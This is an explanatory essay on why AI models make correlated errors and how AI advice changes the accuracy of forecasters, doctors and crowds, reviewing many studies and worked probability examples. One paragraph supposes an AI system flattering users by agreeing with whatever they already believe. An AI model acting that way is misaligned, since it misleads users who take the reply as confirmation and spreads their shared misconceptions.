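### Why good forecasters look correlated

A signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and two forecasters both say so. If it happens, both have an error of −0.2, and if it doesn't, both have an error of +0.8. Their errors match in either case, even though neither forecaster made a mistake.

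If *p* is the forecast, *o* the outcome and *t* the best estimate anyone could have made from the available information, then

$$p - o = (p - t) + (t - o)$$

A forecast's error combines the forecaster's own mistake about the true chance with luck in how the event turns out. If half of all events have a 20 percent chance and half an 80 percent chance, and each forecaster misses the true chance by 20 points, up or down at random and independently of the others, luck has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the mistakes have a variance of 0.04. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is then 0.16/0.20, or 0.80, which is higher than the average for the three AI models even though these forecasters share no mistakes. By the formula, three of them count as only 1.15 independent forecasters, but averaging their forecasts would remove two-thirds of the avoidable squared error.

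Spiro's three models share mistakes that luck can't fully explain. The community's score of 0.084 includes the same luck that affects the models, so luck can account for at most 0.084 of the models' average squared error. The average covariance between two models' errors, calculated from Spiro's figures, is about 0.125, so luck explains at most two-thirds of it. With luck removed, the correlation between the models' errors is still at least about 0.5, which makes the three models worth at most about 1.5 independent forecasters. Part of this remaining correlation may come from news the models lacked rather than from poor judgment.

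All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't capture this shared bias because it measures only how errors vary together around their averages. Averaging the three forecasts wouldn't remove the bias either.

Spiro contrasts the models' correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for people in crowds. These figures may not be comparable, because Spiro didn't calculate the correlation for the people who forecast the same questions. Skilled people would also look highly correlated by this measure, since chance would affect their results in the same way.

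Kohli offers a better comparison, in which people and models answered the same questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges on three datasets, and Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. Even this comparison favors people somewhat, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong.

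### Newer systems

The models in Spiro's study are well behind current ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much more recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 pairs, these three models matched the reference answers 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote matched the reference answers 93.3 percent of the time, hardly better than a single model.

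A second opinion still helps somewhat at this level of correlation. If two models are each right 92 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is right on about 40 percent of the questions that the first gets wrong. An independent model of the same accuracy would be right on 92 percent of them.

Mistakes in the reference answers may account for some of this correlation. Suppose that 4 percent of the reference answers are wrong, and that each model truly errs on 4 percent of questions, independently of the others. Each model would then seem to be wrong 7.7 percent of the time, and the correlation between their apparent errors would be 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation barely moved when some reference answers were wrong, but they tested this on five weaker models, each with two kinds of prompt. These models were wrong on more than a third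 of the questions, so a few bad reference answers made little difference. Bad reference answers cause a larger share of the apparent errors when models are more accurate.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, avoided the problem of luck by comparing forecasts with each other instead of errors. They work for a forecasting company and used 113 questions about real events. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model the company had trained for forecasting differed more. The best team of five forecasts always included more than one model. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but leaving it out lowered the best team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the other could largely replace it.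 With so few questions, the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Some pairs of systems may be close to independent on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 questions and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while the correlation among a group of other models was still 0.84 after an adjustment for difficulty. Yet in Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini were the most alike of all 36 pairs, at 0.60. Two systems that differ on one test may therefore not differ on another.

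### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong without choosing the same answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to count how often models' wrong answers match.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if they picked wrong answers at random |
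|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

For nearly every pair of models, wrong answers matched more often than they would if chosen at random. That baseline is easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If independent models that miss a question each pick the same tempting option 75 percent of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two, their wrong answers will match 59 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters for explaining why models agree, but makes little difference to someone who gets the same wrong answer from two of them.

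More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement was about 5 percentage points higher. Errors in the answer key could again explain part of this trend, because the best models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern on one set of questions, where the errors of the three leading models were more correlated (0.56) than those of five weaker ones (0.20). On a second set, about the safety of responses, the errors of three Gemini models were no more correlated than those of the weaker models.

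Shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, but unequal accuracy can have the same effect. As an earlier example showed, a majority vote of three independent people can be less accurate than the best of them. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that voting beat the best member in only about 10 percent of three-model groups, but this result doesn't separate the two causes either.

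### Possible causes of shared errors

Of the possible reasons that models make the same mistakes, shared components have the most direct evidence. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models built on the same architecture gave the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two from the same company did so 6.6 points more often. But these effects are small compared with the overlap between models with no known connection. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between errors was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.40 among Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies.

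Similar training could also make models alike. Companies typically adjust their models to produce responses that people rate highly, and Spiro suggests that this may give the models the same habits. Hossain and colleagues tested a related idea by training three small models to match human preferences. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the training was very brief (100 steps on about 200 examples) and the direction of the effect depended on which models the researchers included.

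The third proposed cause is overlapping training data, since every large model learns from much of the same public internet. None of these studies varied the data, so the evidence is indirect. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese school exams by how well students did on them, and separately by how well each model did. The rankings for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, which come from different companies, were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.86), but Qwen's ranking was almost unrelated to the students' (0.04). The two models must therefore agree because of something they share and the students lack, not simply because some exams are hard for everyone. That could be data, training methods or both.

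### Different answers from the same system

People who consult the same system don't all get the same answer. Most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies. Users also phrase questions differently, and a system may tailor its answer to information it has about them or lean toward the view they seem to hold. Because of this variation, it might seem that pooling many users' answers would cancel many of the system's errors.

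In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They split each error into two parts: the model's average error on that question, and the distance of the individual answer from the model's average answer. The first part accounted for about 91 percent of the variance in a typical model's errors. Averaging a model's answers reduces only the second part. If the truth is 1,000 and the answers scatter around 100,000, their average will still be close to 100,000. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7 percent.

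In this experiment, answers from one model were practically independent on any given question but strongly correlated across questions. This is possible for the same reason that the judges in Dietrich's example could vote independently and still all be misled by a false confession. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the randomness setting, the answers became about four times as spread out, but the error of a team's average changed by about 1 percent at most. Combining five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6 percent less error than the five single-model teams had on average, but didn't clearly beat the best of the five.

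On yes-or-no questions, asking a model repeatedly and taking the majority answer can correct occasional mistakes, but not a mistake the model makes most of the time. If a model is right 70 percent of the time on a question, a majority of 15 answers is right 95 percent of the time. If it is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 21 percent of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that the right answer is often missing from all of a model's answers, so a better way of choosing among them won't always solve this.

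Repeated sampling is even less useful with models that reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. The answers also varied enough for a vote to matter on 2.7 times fewer problems.

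Variation in the system's answers can still protect a group whose members don't always follow them. Suppose each person follows the system half the time and is otherwise right 60 percent of the time. If the system gives everyone the same wrong answer, only 30 percent are right. If it gives 45 percent of its users the right answer, then 52.5 percent are right (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6), and the majority of a large group is correct. However, a system that varies will also mislead some people on questions where its usual answer is right.

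Unlike random variation, wording and flattery can push many answers in the same direction, as when many people use the same phrasing or a company builds a template into its product. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable tendency for a model's answers to certain questions to be right or wrong together when it answered independently, but this pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or a set of worked examples.

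If an AI system flattered users by agreeing with whatever they already believed, a group of independent people would stay independent, but none would become more accurate, and each might mistake the reply for confirmation. If most of them started with the same misconception, the system would repeat it to everyone who held it. The studies above used standard prompts, so they don't measure how much flattery or personal context changes the overlap between users' errors.

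### What visible disagreement reveals

Someone who consults several systems can see how many take each side, but not which side is right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how much disagreement to expect from advisers who are independent and equally accurate. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side.

Suppose there are 20 advisers, each right 90 percent of the time. All 20 are right with probability 0.12 (0.9 to the twentieth power), and exactly one is wrong with probability 0.27. At least two are therefore wrong about 61 percent of the time, which makes the panel look divided, even though its majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. With *K* advisers of accuracy *p*, and *q* = 1 − *p*, the probability of a visible split is

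$$P_{\text{split}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp + q) - p^{K-1}(Kq + p)$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Swapping *p* and *q* leaves the result unchanged. Advisers who are right 30 percent of the time therefore split as often as advisers who are right 70 percent of the time, so how often a panel disagrees can't show whether its majority is usually right.

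As a panel grows, both a visible split and a correct majority become almost certain. Each added adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly *p* and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*pq*). These factors are equal when *p* is 0.8. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, starting at 14 advisers if each is right 70 percent of the time. A split panel's majority can still be right, so a split doesn't mean the panel has become unreliable. The size of the majority is more useful than whether the panel is split. Among those 14 advisers, the majority is right 94 percent of the time overall but 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

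Too little disagreement among advisers can be a warning sign that they share errors. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for a panel that splits less often than independent advisers would. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time would split on 95 percent of questions. In simulations, moderately correlated advisers split on 82.5 percent and strongly correlated ones on 63 percent. The chance that all 14 were wrong rose from about one in 20 million for independent advisers to one in 2,000 with moderate correlation and one in 66 with strong correlation.

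A deficit of splits can result from easy questions or unequal accuracy as well as from shared error. If the 14 advisers are each right 89 percent of the time on half of the questions and 51 percent of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 0.7, but they split on only 73 percent of questions, even though they err independently on each one. In a small panel, one weak adviser who often dissents alone can also lower the number of splits. The absence of a deficit doesn't prove independence either. Sasahara and colleagues describe four advisers with an accuracy of 0.7 and positively correlated errors who split 40 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for independent advisers.

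Kohli's panel of nine models was much less accurate than a panel of independent models would be. The models were right about 68 percent of the time on average, so if they were independent and all questions were equally hard, all nine would be right on about 3 percent of questions and all wrong on almost none. Instead, all nine were right on 29 percent and all wrong on 5 percent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. To allow for difficulty, Kohli sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall.

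But the Vietnamese exams suggest that what is hard for people can be a poor guide to what is hard for AI. Sorting questions by how often AI systems miss them instead would hide shared mistakes, because a question that all the systems got wrong would be counted as hard. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) therefore gives the most weight to easy questions that several models get wrong, since independent models would rarely fail on the same ones.

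## Experiments with groups of people who consult AI

Advice from an AI system can also help individuals while harming the group. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) reported this pattern early on, using experiments, an analytical model and a simulation. AI advice made people's choices more accurate but also more alike, and it reduced "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people who had consulted the AI were far less effective than groups who had not.

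This loss matters because a crowd can correct an AI only on questions where its members know better. If too many of them copy the AI, a majority that would have corrected its mistake repeats it instead. Fügener and colleagues propose personalizing the advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups in their study. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) raises the same concern about decision aids in general, which make individuals more accurate but may make a crowd's predictions less varied.

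Later studies have had mixed results, partly because they tested different kinds of advice on people with very different skills.

### Forecasters with AI assistants

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the ruble's exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Each person could consult one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The researchers told one of these to follow good forecasting practice and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The third, given to the control group, was an older model that gave no forecasts.

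The table gives the average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower is better.

| Assistant | Individual error, six questions | Pooled error, six questions | Individual error, five questions | Pooled error, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good forecasting practice | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

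Across all six questions, both GPT-4 Turbo assistants reduced individual error by about a quarter, and neither made the pooled forecast worse. But one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on these results. Some people may have confused computing power with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, both assistants still made individuals more accurate, but the pooled error with the overconfident assistant was almost twice the control group's. The better assistant still did not make the pooled forecast worse.

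The assistants' own forecasts suggest why. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant for direct answers, all six were too high, including by 471 percent for migrants and 322 percent for the number of AI papers. Pooling people's forecasts doesn't cancel errors in the same direction. The better assistant was off by 20 and 55 percent on the same two questions, with one answer too high and the other too low.

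This is only suggestive evidence of harm to the group, because Schoenegger and colleagues decided after seeing the data to exclude the Bitcoin question, which left only five. They also don't make clear whether the pooled error is the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors. If the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 120, the median forecast has an error of 0, but the median of their errors is 20. Only the error of the median forecast measures how well the group did. They conclude that AI assistance did not consistently make the pooled forecast worse, and remain largely agnostic about its overall effect.

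### A community of skilled forecasters

Spiro looked for AI's influence outside the laboratory, among people who forecast events on Metaculus. The study used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November with its first after the start of February 2023.

The community's forecasts had moved slightly toward the AI models' predictions (a correlation of 0.20), but both tended toward the eventual outcome. After Spiro adjusted for this, a gap of 20 percentage points between the AI forecast and the community's was associated with a shift of only about half a percentage point toward the AI. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from half a point away from the AI to one and a half points toward it.

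The study had little chance of finding an effect. If the true effect was as small as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23 percent of the time. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and were much more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. The site combines forecasts by taking a weighted median, which hardly moves if only a minority of people copy an AI. February 2023 was also only two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the three models that Spiro used to measure AI's influence did not exist yet.

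Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models were most biased. Before ChatGPT, their biases were strongly correlated across five topics (0.87). For example, both overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce. Spiro suggests that the models had learned people's existing biases from their training data and could therefore reinforce errors people already make.

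That may be true, but only 60 questions came from the later period, six of them about health, and the change in the correlation was not statistically significant. Luck also affects people's and models' errors in the same way, as it does when two models forecast the same events. If, by chance, few of the technology events happened, both people and models would seem to have overestimated how likely they were.

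### A list of possibilities instead of one answer

A shared adviser can make both individuals and groups more accurate. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, used data on 290 British doctors who had diagnosed fictitious patients, some using a computer system that listed possible diagnoses. They combined the doctors into virtual groups of three to nine and took each group's most common diagnosis. The groups were most accurate when their members had seen the list before collecting most of the information about the patient.

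This is the opposite of what Fügener and colleagues found, and the form of the advice may explain the difference. A list can remind doctors of a disease they would have overlooked while leaving each to decide which diagnosis fits, whereas a single recommendation pushes everyone toward the same answer. Blanchard and colleagues did not compare the two forms directly, so this explanation is untested.

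### How often people follow right and wrong advice

In the opinion-leader model, whether copying harms a large crowd depends on how often people follow the leader. The largest recent measurement of this rate is in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos, and the AI was right 77 percent of the time. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, the person switched 34 percent of the time if the AI was right and 20 percent if it was wrong.

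Switching to the AI's answer made individuals more accurate overall. In every hundred cases, people disagreed with the AI about 21 times when it was right and 13 times when it was wrong. At the rates they switched, they gained about seven correct answers and lost fewer than three. Switching every time would have gained about 21 and lost 13, a larger net improvement.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found more copying in an online experiment in Japan. In one part, 84 people each received advice from a single AI on 50 cases. Depending on the task, they predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. The AI was right on 70 percent of cases, and people were right on 64 percent before seeing its advice.

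To apply the model to a particular question, let *h* be the share of people who would answer it correctly without advice. Among people whose answer differs from the AI's, let *f*<sub>R</sub> be the share who switch when the AI is right, and *f*<sub>W</sub> the share who switch when it is wrong. After the advice, the share of people who are right is

$$h + (1-h)\,f_R \quad \text{(AI right)}, \qquad h\,(1-f_W) \quad \text{(AI wrong)}$$

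A large majority is right if this share exceeds one half. The table shows how many people would have to know the answer beforehand.

| Source of the follow rates | Switch to right advice | Switch to wrong advice | Must know the answer if the AI is right | Must know the answer if the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | | | over 50% | over 50% |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | over 24% | over 62.5% |
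| Tsuchiya and Baba, reoffending | 36% | 27% | over 22% | over 68% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, dating | 42% | 44% | over 14% | over 89% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, income | 59% | 51% | none | impossible |

In the income task, more than half of the people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, whether it was right or wrong. A large crowd behaving this way would side with the AI on every question and be right 70 percent of the time.

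The last column restates the opinion-leader threshold as a minimum competence instead of a maximum follow rate. The original model assumes that people are as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the rest. Under that assumption, a large crowd of the people in the ten datasets would almost always be right, even when the AI was wrong, because they were right about 69 percent of the time on their own, above the 62.5 percent minimum. At 64 percent, the people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment would fall below the minimum in all three tasks, so a large crowd of them would be only as accurate as the AI.

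But the assumption is false, because many of the questions that are hard for the AI are also hard for people. The averages reported by Berger and colleagues imply that people were right in about 57 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong (13 of every 23). In a second analysis in the same paper, when the AI was wrong and one person was right, a second person working without advice was right only 47 percent of the time.

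If a fifth of those who know the answer give it up, the share answering correctly falls from 57 percent to 45, or from 47 percent to 38 on the lower figure. Either way, a large crowd would repeat a typical mistake by the AI, and the crowd's accuracy would be close to the AI's 77 percent. Copying causes the crowd's mistake if the starting share is 57 percent, because it turns a correct majority into a wrong one. If the share is 47 percent, the majority was already wrong and copying only makes it larger.

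The model also treats all questions of each kind as equally hard. In practice, difficulty varies, so advice will correct some majority verdicts and make others wrong. At the follow rates in the ten datasets, advice corrects the majority when the AI is right and between 24 and 50 percent of people would have answered correctly without it. It makes the majority wrong when the AI is wrong and between 50 and 62.5 percent would have answered correctly. The first range is twice as wide, and the AI was right more than three times as often as it was wrong. Advice may therefore help even a large crowd, although it makes the crowd repeat more of the AI's errors. Testing this would require counting the questions in each range.

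These follow rates are also averages. Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched almost every time and others hardly ever. As in the earlier examples, a crowd loses more accuracy if its best-informed members do most of the copying.

### Telling good advice from bad

As an earlier example showed, copying need not harm a large crowd if people can sense when the adviser is wrong. The people in these experiments were not good at this. In the ten datasets, they were less than twice as likely to switch to right advice as to wrong advice, and in the dating task they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice.

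Seeing an AI's explanations did not clearly improve people's overall ability to tell right advice from wrong in the data analyzed by Berger and colleagues. Four of their datasets included people who saw explanations, in 16 versions and with 50,390 further decisions. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing as well as a right one, so it helps only if people can find the flaw when the answer is wrong.

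### Answering before seeing the advice

In Berger and colleagues' alternative to AI advice, a person and the AI answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure using answers people had given without advice. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

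The procedure works because the second person has no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time, whereas people who had already answered switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time. But the second person also agreed more often with the AI's wrong answers. By the rounded averages, the procedure produces about eight more correct answers per hundred cases than people working alone, about the same gain as accepting every answer from the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the same method, found it up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people, with 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments.

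Answering first does not protect people's independence if they then revise their answers. In a small study, *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders, then reconsidered after seeing an AI's diagnoses. The specialists corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their initial errors. Their final diagnoses were right in 37 to 43 of the 47 cases that the AI got right, but in at most three of the 35 that it got wrong. A majority vote among the five could have corrected at most four of the AI's mistakes.

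Six other doctors saw the AI's diagnoses from the start, and each correctly diagnosed between 3 and 14 of the 35 cases the AI got wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI advice influences people more when it arrives after they have made up their minds. That would be surprising, given how firmly people kept to their first answers in the ten datasets. The difference may simply reflect who was in each group, since there were only 11 doctors in total and no doctor was in both groups. The five specialists also rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, so they had probably misdiagnosed most of the 35 cases before they saw the AI's advice.

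Answering first therefore gives the group independent judgments only if someone records the first answers, as with the independent impressions described earlier.

### Advice from several systems

People who consult several AI systems can take disagreement as a sign to be careful, because the systems sometimes give different answers. In the rest of their first study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave 176 people advice from three or five AIs. The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that predict using a series of yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but which 35 varied between AIs.

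Three advisers were somewhat better than one in the income and dating tasks. Average individual accuracy in the income task was 73.7 percent with three advisers and 70.6 percent with one, and median accuracy in the dating task was 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. In the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent, but the AIs were decision trees that had all been trained on the same 500 cases.

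The next table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority of three AIs switched to its answer.

| Task | All three right | All three wrong | Two of three right | Two of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

When the AIs all agreed on a different answer, most people gave up their own, even if it was right. At these rates, a unanimous mistake by the AIs would leave most of a group wrong even if every member had started with the right answer. The figures for unanimous mistakes are rough, because all three AIs could have been wrong together on at most 15 of the 50 cases.

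A single dissenting AI roughly halved the rate at which people switched to a wrong answer. A large crowd could then still be right when most of the AIs were wrong, if enough of its members started with the right answer. The share needed ranged from 67 percent in the reoffending task to 83 percent in the income task. But dissent reduced switching to right answers almost as much. People seem to have responded to how many AIs were on each side and hardly at all to whether the advice was correct. That is sensible if unanimous advice is right more often. It is riskier when the advisers share errors, as systems from different companies do, because their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems.

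When one of five AIs disagreed with the others, switching fell from 67 to 38 percent in the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 percent in the dating task. The drop in the income task, from 88 to 74 percent, was not statistically significant. When the AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy in any task. In a second study, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change how often people followed them.

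Tsuchiya and Baba measured the accuracy of individuals, but not of a group's combined answer. A third adviser made individuals slightly more accurate, but it could still make the group less accurate if people who would have outvoted a wrong answer adopt it because all three advisers agree on it.

### Adding AI to the group

People can also keep their judgments independent by treating the AI as another group member and looking at its answer only after everyone has answered. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses that doctors had submitted to an online platform. They gave the cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. They then combined the lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses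 and to more accurate sources.

Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than individual doctors, individual models, groups of only doctors, or groups of only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor, partly because the models were accurate. The five models together did better than 85 percent of the doctors on the cases those doctors had diagnosed.

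Adding even one doctor improved the models' results, although most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different errors. A doctor's list contained the right diagnosis 51 percent of the time overall. When a given model missed the diagnosis, the doctor's list still contained it 30 to 38 percent of the time, usually in first place. This figure would also have been about 51 percent if the errors were unrelated, so the errors partly overlapped.

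A doctor who is right in a third of the cases that a model misses would be outvoted if the model and several other doctors had to choose between two answers. But in open-ended diagnosis, the right answer can win with well under half of the support, as in List and Goodin's version of the jury theorem. This may be one reason pooling did better here than the yes-or-no threshold would suggest.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports a similar benefit in a different task, recognizing objects in images with heavy visual noise. Adding a person to a team of one or more machines always improved the team's accuracy. The method weights each answer by its confidence, so a person has the most influence when their confidence is high and the machines' confidence is low.

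### When the AI is much better than the people

People can improve on an AI's accuracy only if the AI isn't too much more accurate than they are. Suppose two people are each right 70 percent of the time and all errors are independent. When they agree with each other but not with the AI, they should overrule it only if it is right less than about 84 percent of the time. The tie-breaking procedure lets two people who agree overrule the AI, however good it is. This would raise accuracy to 81 percent if the AI alone is right 77 percent of the time, but lower it to 91 percent if the AI alone is right 99 percent of the time.

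A larger group can still improve on a very accurate AI, but only if its members are usually right where the AI is wrong. In the ten datasets, people were right in only about half of those cases. Pooling more people will not help if the mistakes of better systems are even harder to recognize, though a few independent reviewers may be enough if those mistakes are obvious to people.

The most accuracy a group can lose by copying an AI also shrinks as the AI improves. When the AI is right, following it can only add correct votes, so copying can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one only when the AI is wrong. The loss in group accuracy therefore can't exceed the AI's error rate, which is 23 percentage points for an AI that is right 77 percent of the time and one point for an AI that is right 99 percent of the time. The loss is below this maximum if the group would have made some of the same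 mistakes without the AI.

Today's leading systems are far more accurate than the ones in these experiments, several of which date from 2023 or early 2024, so on the same questions people would gain less by overruling the AI and lose less by copying it. But the effect in practice depends on the AI's error rate on the questions people actually ask. If people bring harder questions to better systems, that rate may fall much more slowly than the error rate on tests.

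## When people act separately on the same advice

Most people who consult an AI system act alone on questions about their own health, money or travel. They don't pool their answers in a vote, so copying the system can't make a majority verdict less accurate. But copying still changes how their mistakes are distributed, which sometimes matters more than the number of mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 people face the same question. They can all copy an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time, or each judge independently and be right 80 percent of the time.

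| | All copy an adviser at 0.9 | All judge independently at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 100 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 300 | 13 |
| Chance that nobody errs | 0.90 | practically zero |
| Chance that more than 250 err | 0.10 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that everyone errs | 0.10 | practically zero |

Copying halves the average number of errors, from 200 to 100, and it would lower the average for any group whose members are right less than 90 percent of the time on their own. But nine times in ten the copiers make no errors, and one time in ten all 1,000 are wrong together, while the independent group nearly always makes between 175 and 225 errors.

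Each person who copies cuts their own risk of error from 20 to 10 percent. Someone who picks a dull film is no worse off if 999 others pick it too. If the harm from an error doesn't depend on how many other people err, only the average number of errors matters, so copying is better.

When people share a limited resource, it matters whether they err at the same time. Suppose that each error sends someone to a clinic that can treat 300 people. The independent group practically never fills it. The copiers usually send nobody, but when the adviser is wrong, all 1,000 of them need the clinic and 700 go untreated. Copying therefore halves the average number of people who need the clinic, but raises the average number left untreated from almost zero to 70 per question.

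Shared errors also matter when people serve as each other's backup. If two engineers inspect a bridge independently and each misses a fault 20 percent of the time, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If both rely on the adviser, they both miss it whenever the adviser does, which is 10 percent of the time.

Some losses become irreversible only when everyone suffers them at once. If a fifth of a region's farmers lose their crop, the others can lend them seed, but nobody has seed to lend if every farmer loses the crop by following the same bad advice. If the chance of this is one in ten each year, it is 65 percent likely to happen at least once in a decade. Spiro compares reliance on similar AI systems to planting a single crop variety, and to banks that use the same risk models and look diversified until they fail together.

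Shared errors can be easier to repair if there is time, because a company can correct one wrong answer for all its users, while someone would have to find 200 separate mistakes one by one. People fail together only if they ask the same question, or questions that the adviser gets wrong for the same reason. If 1,000 people ask 1,000 unrelated questions of an adviser that is wrong 10% of the time, it will nearly always give between 80 and 120 wrong answers.

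### Chatbots and the 2026 US midterms

Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The testers asked them questions that people often type into Google. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on some fact. 5.9 percent of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

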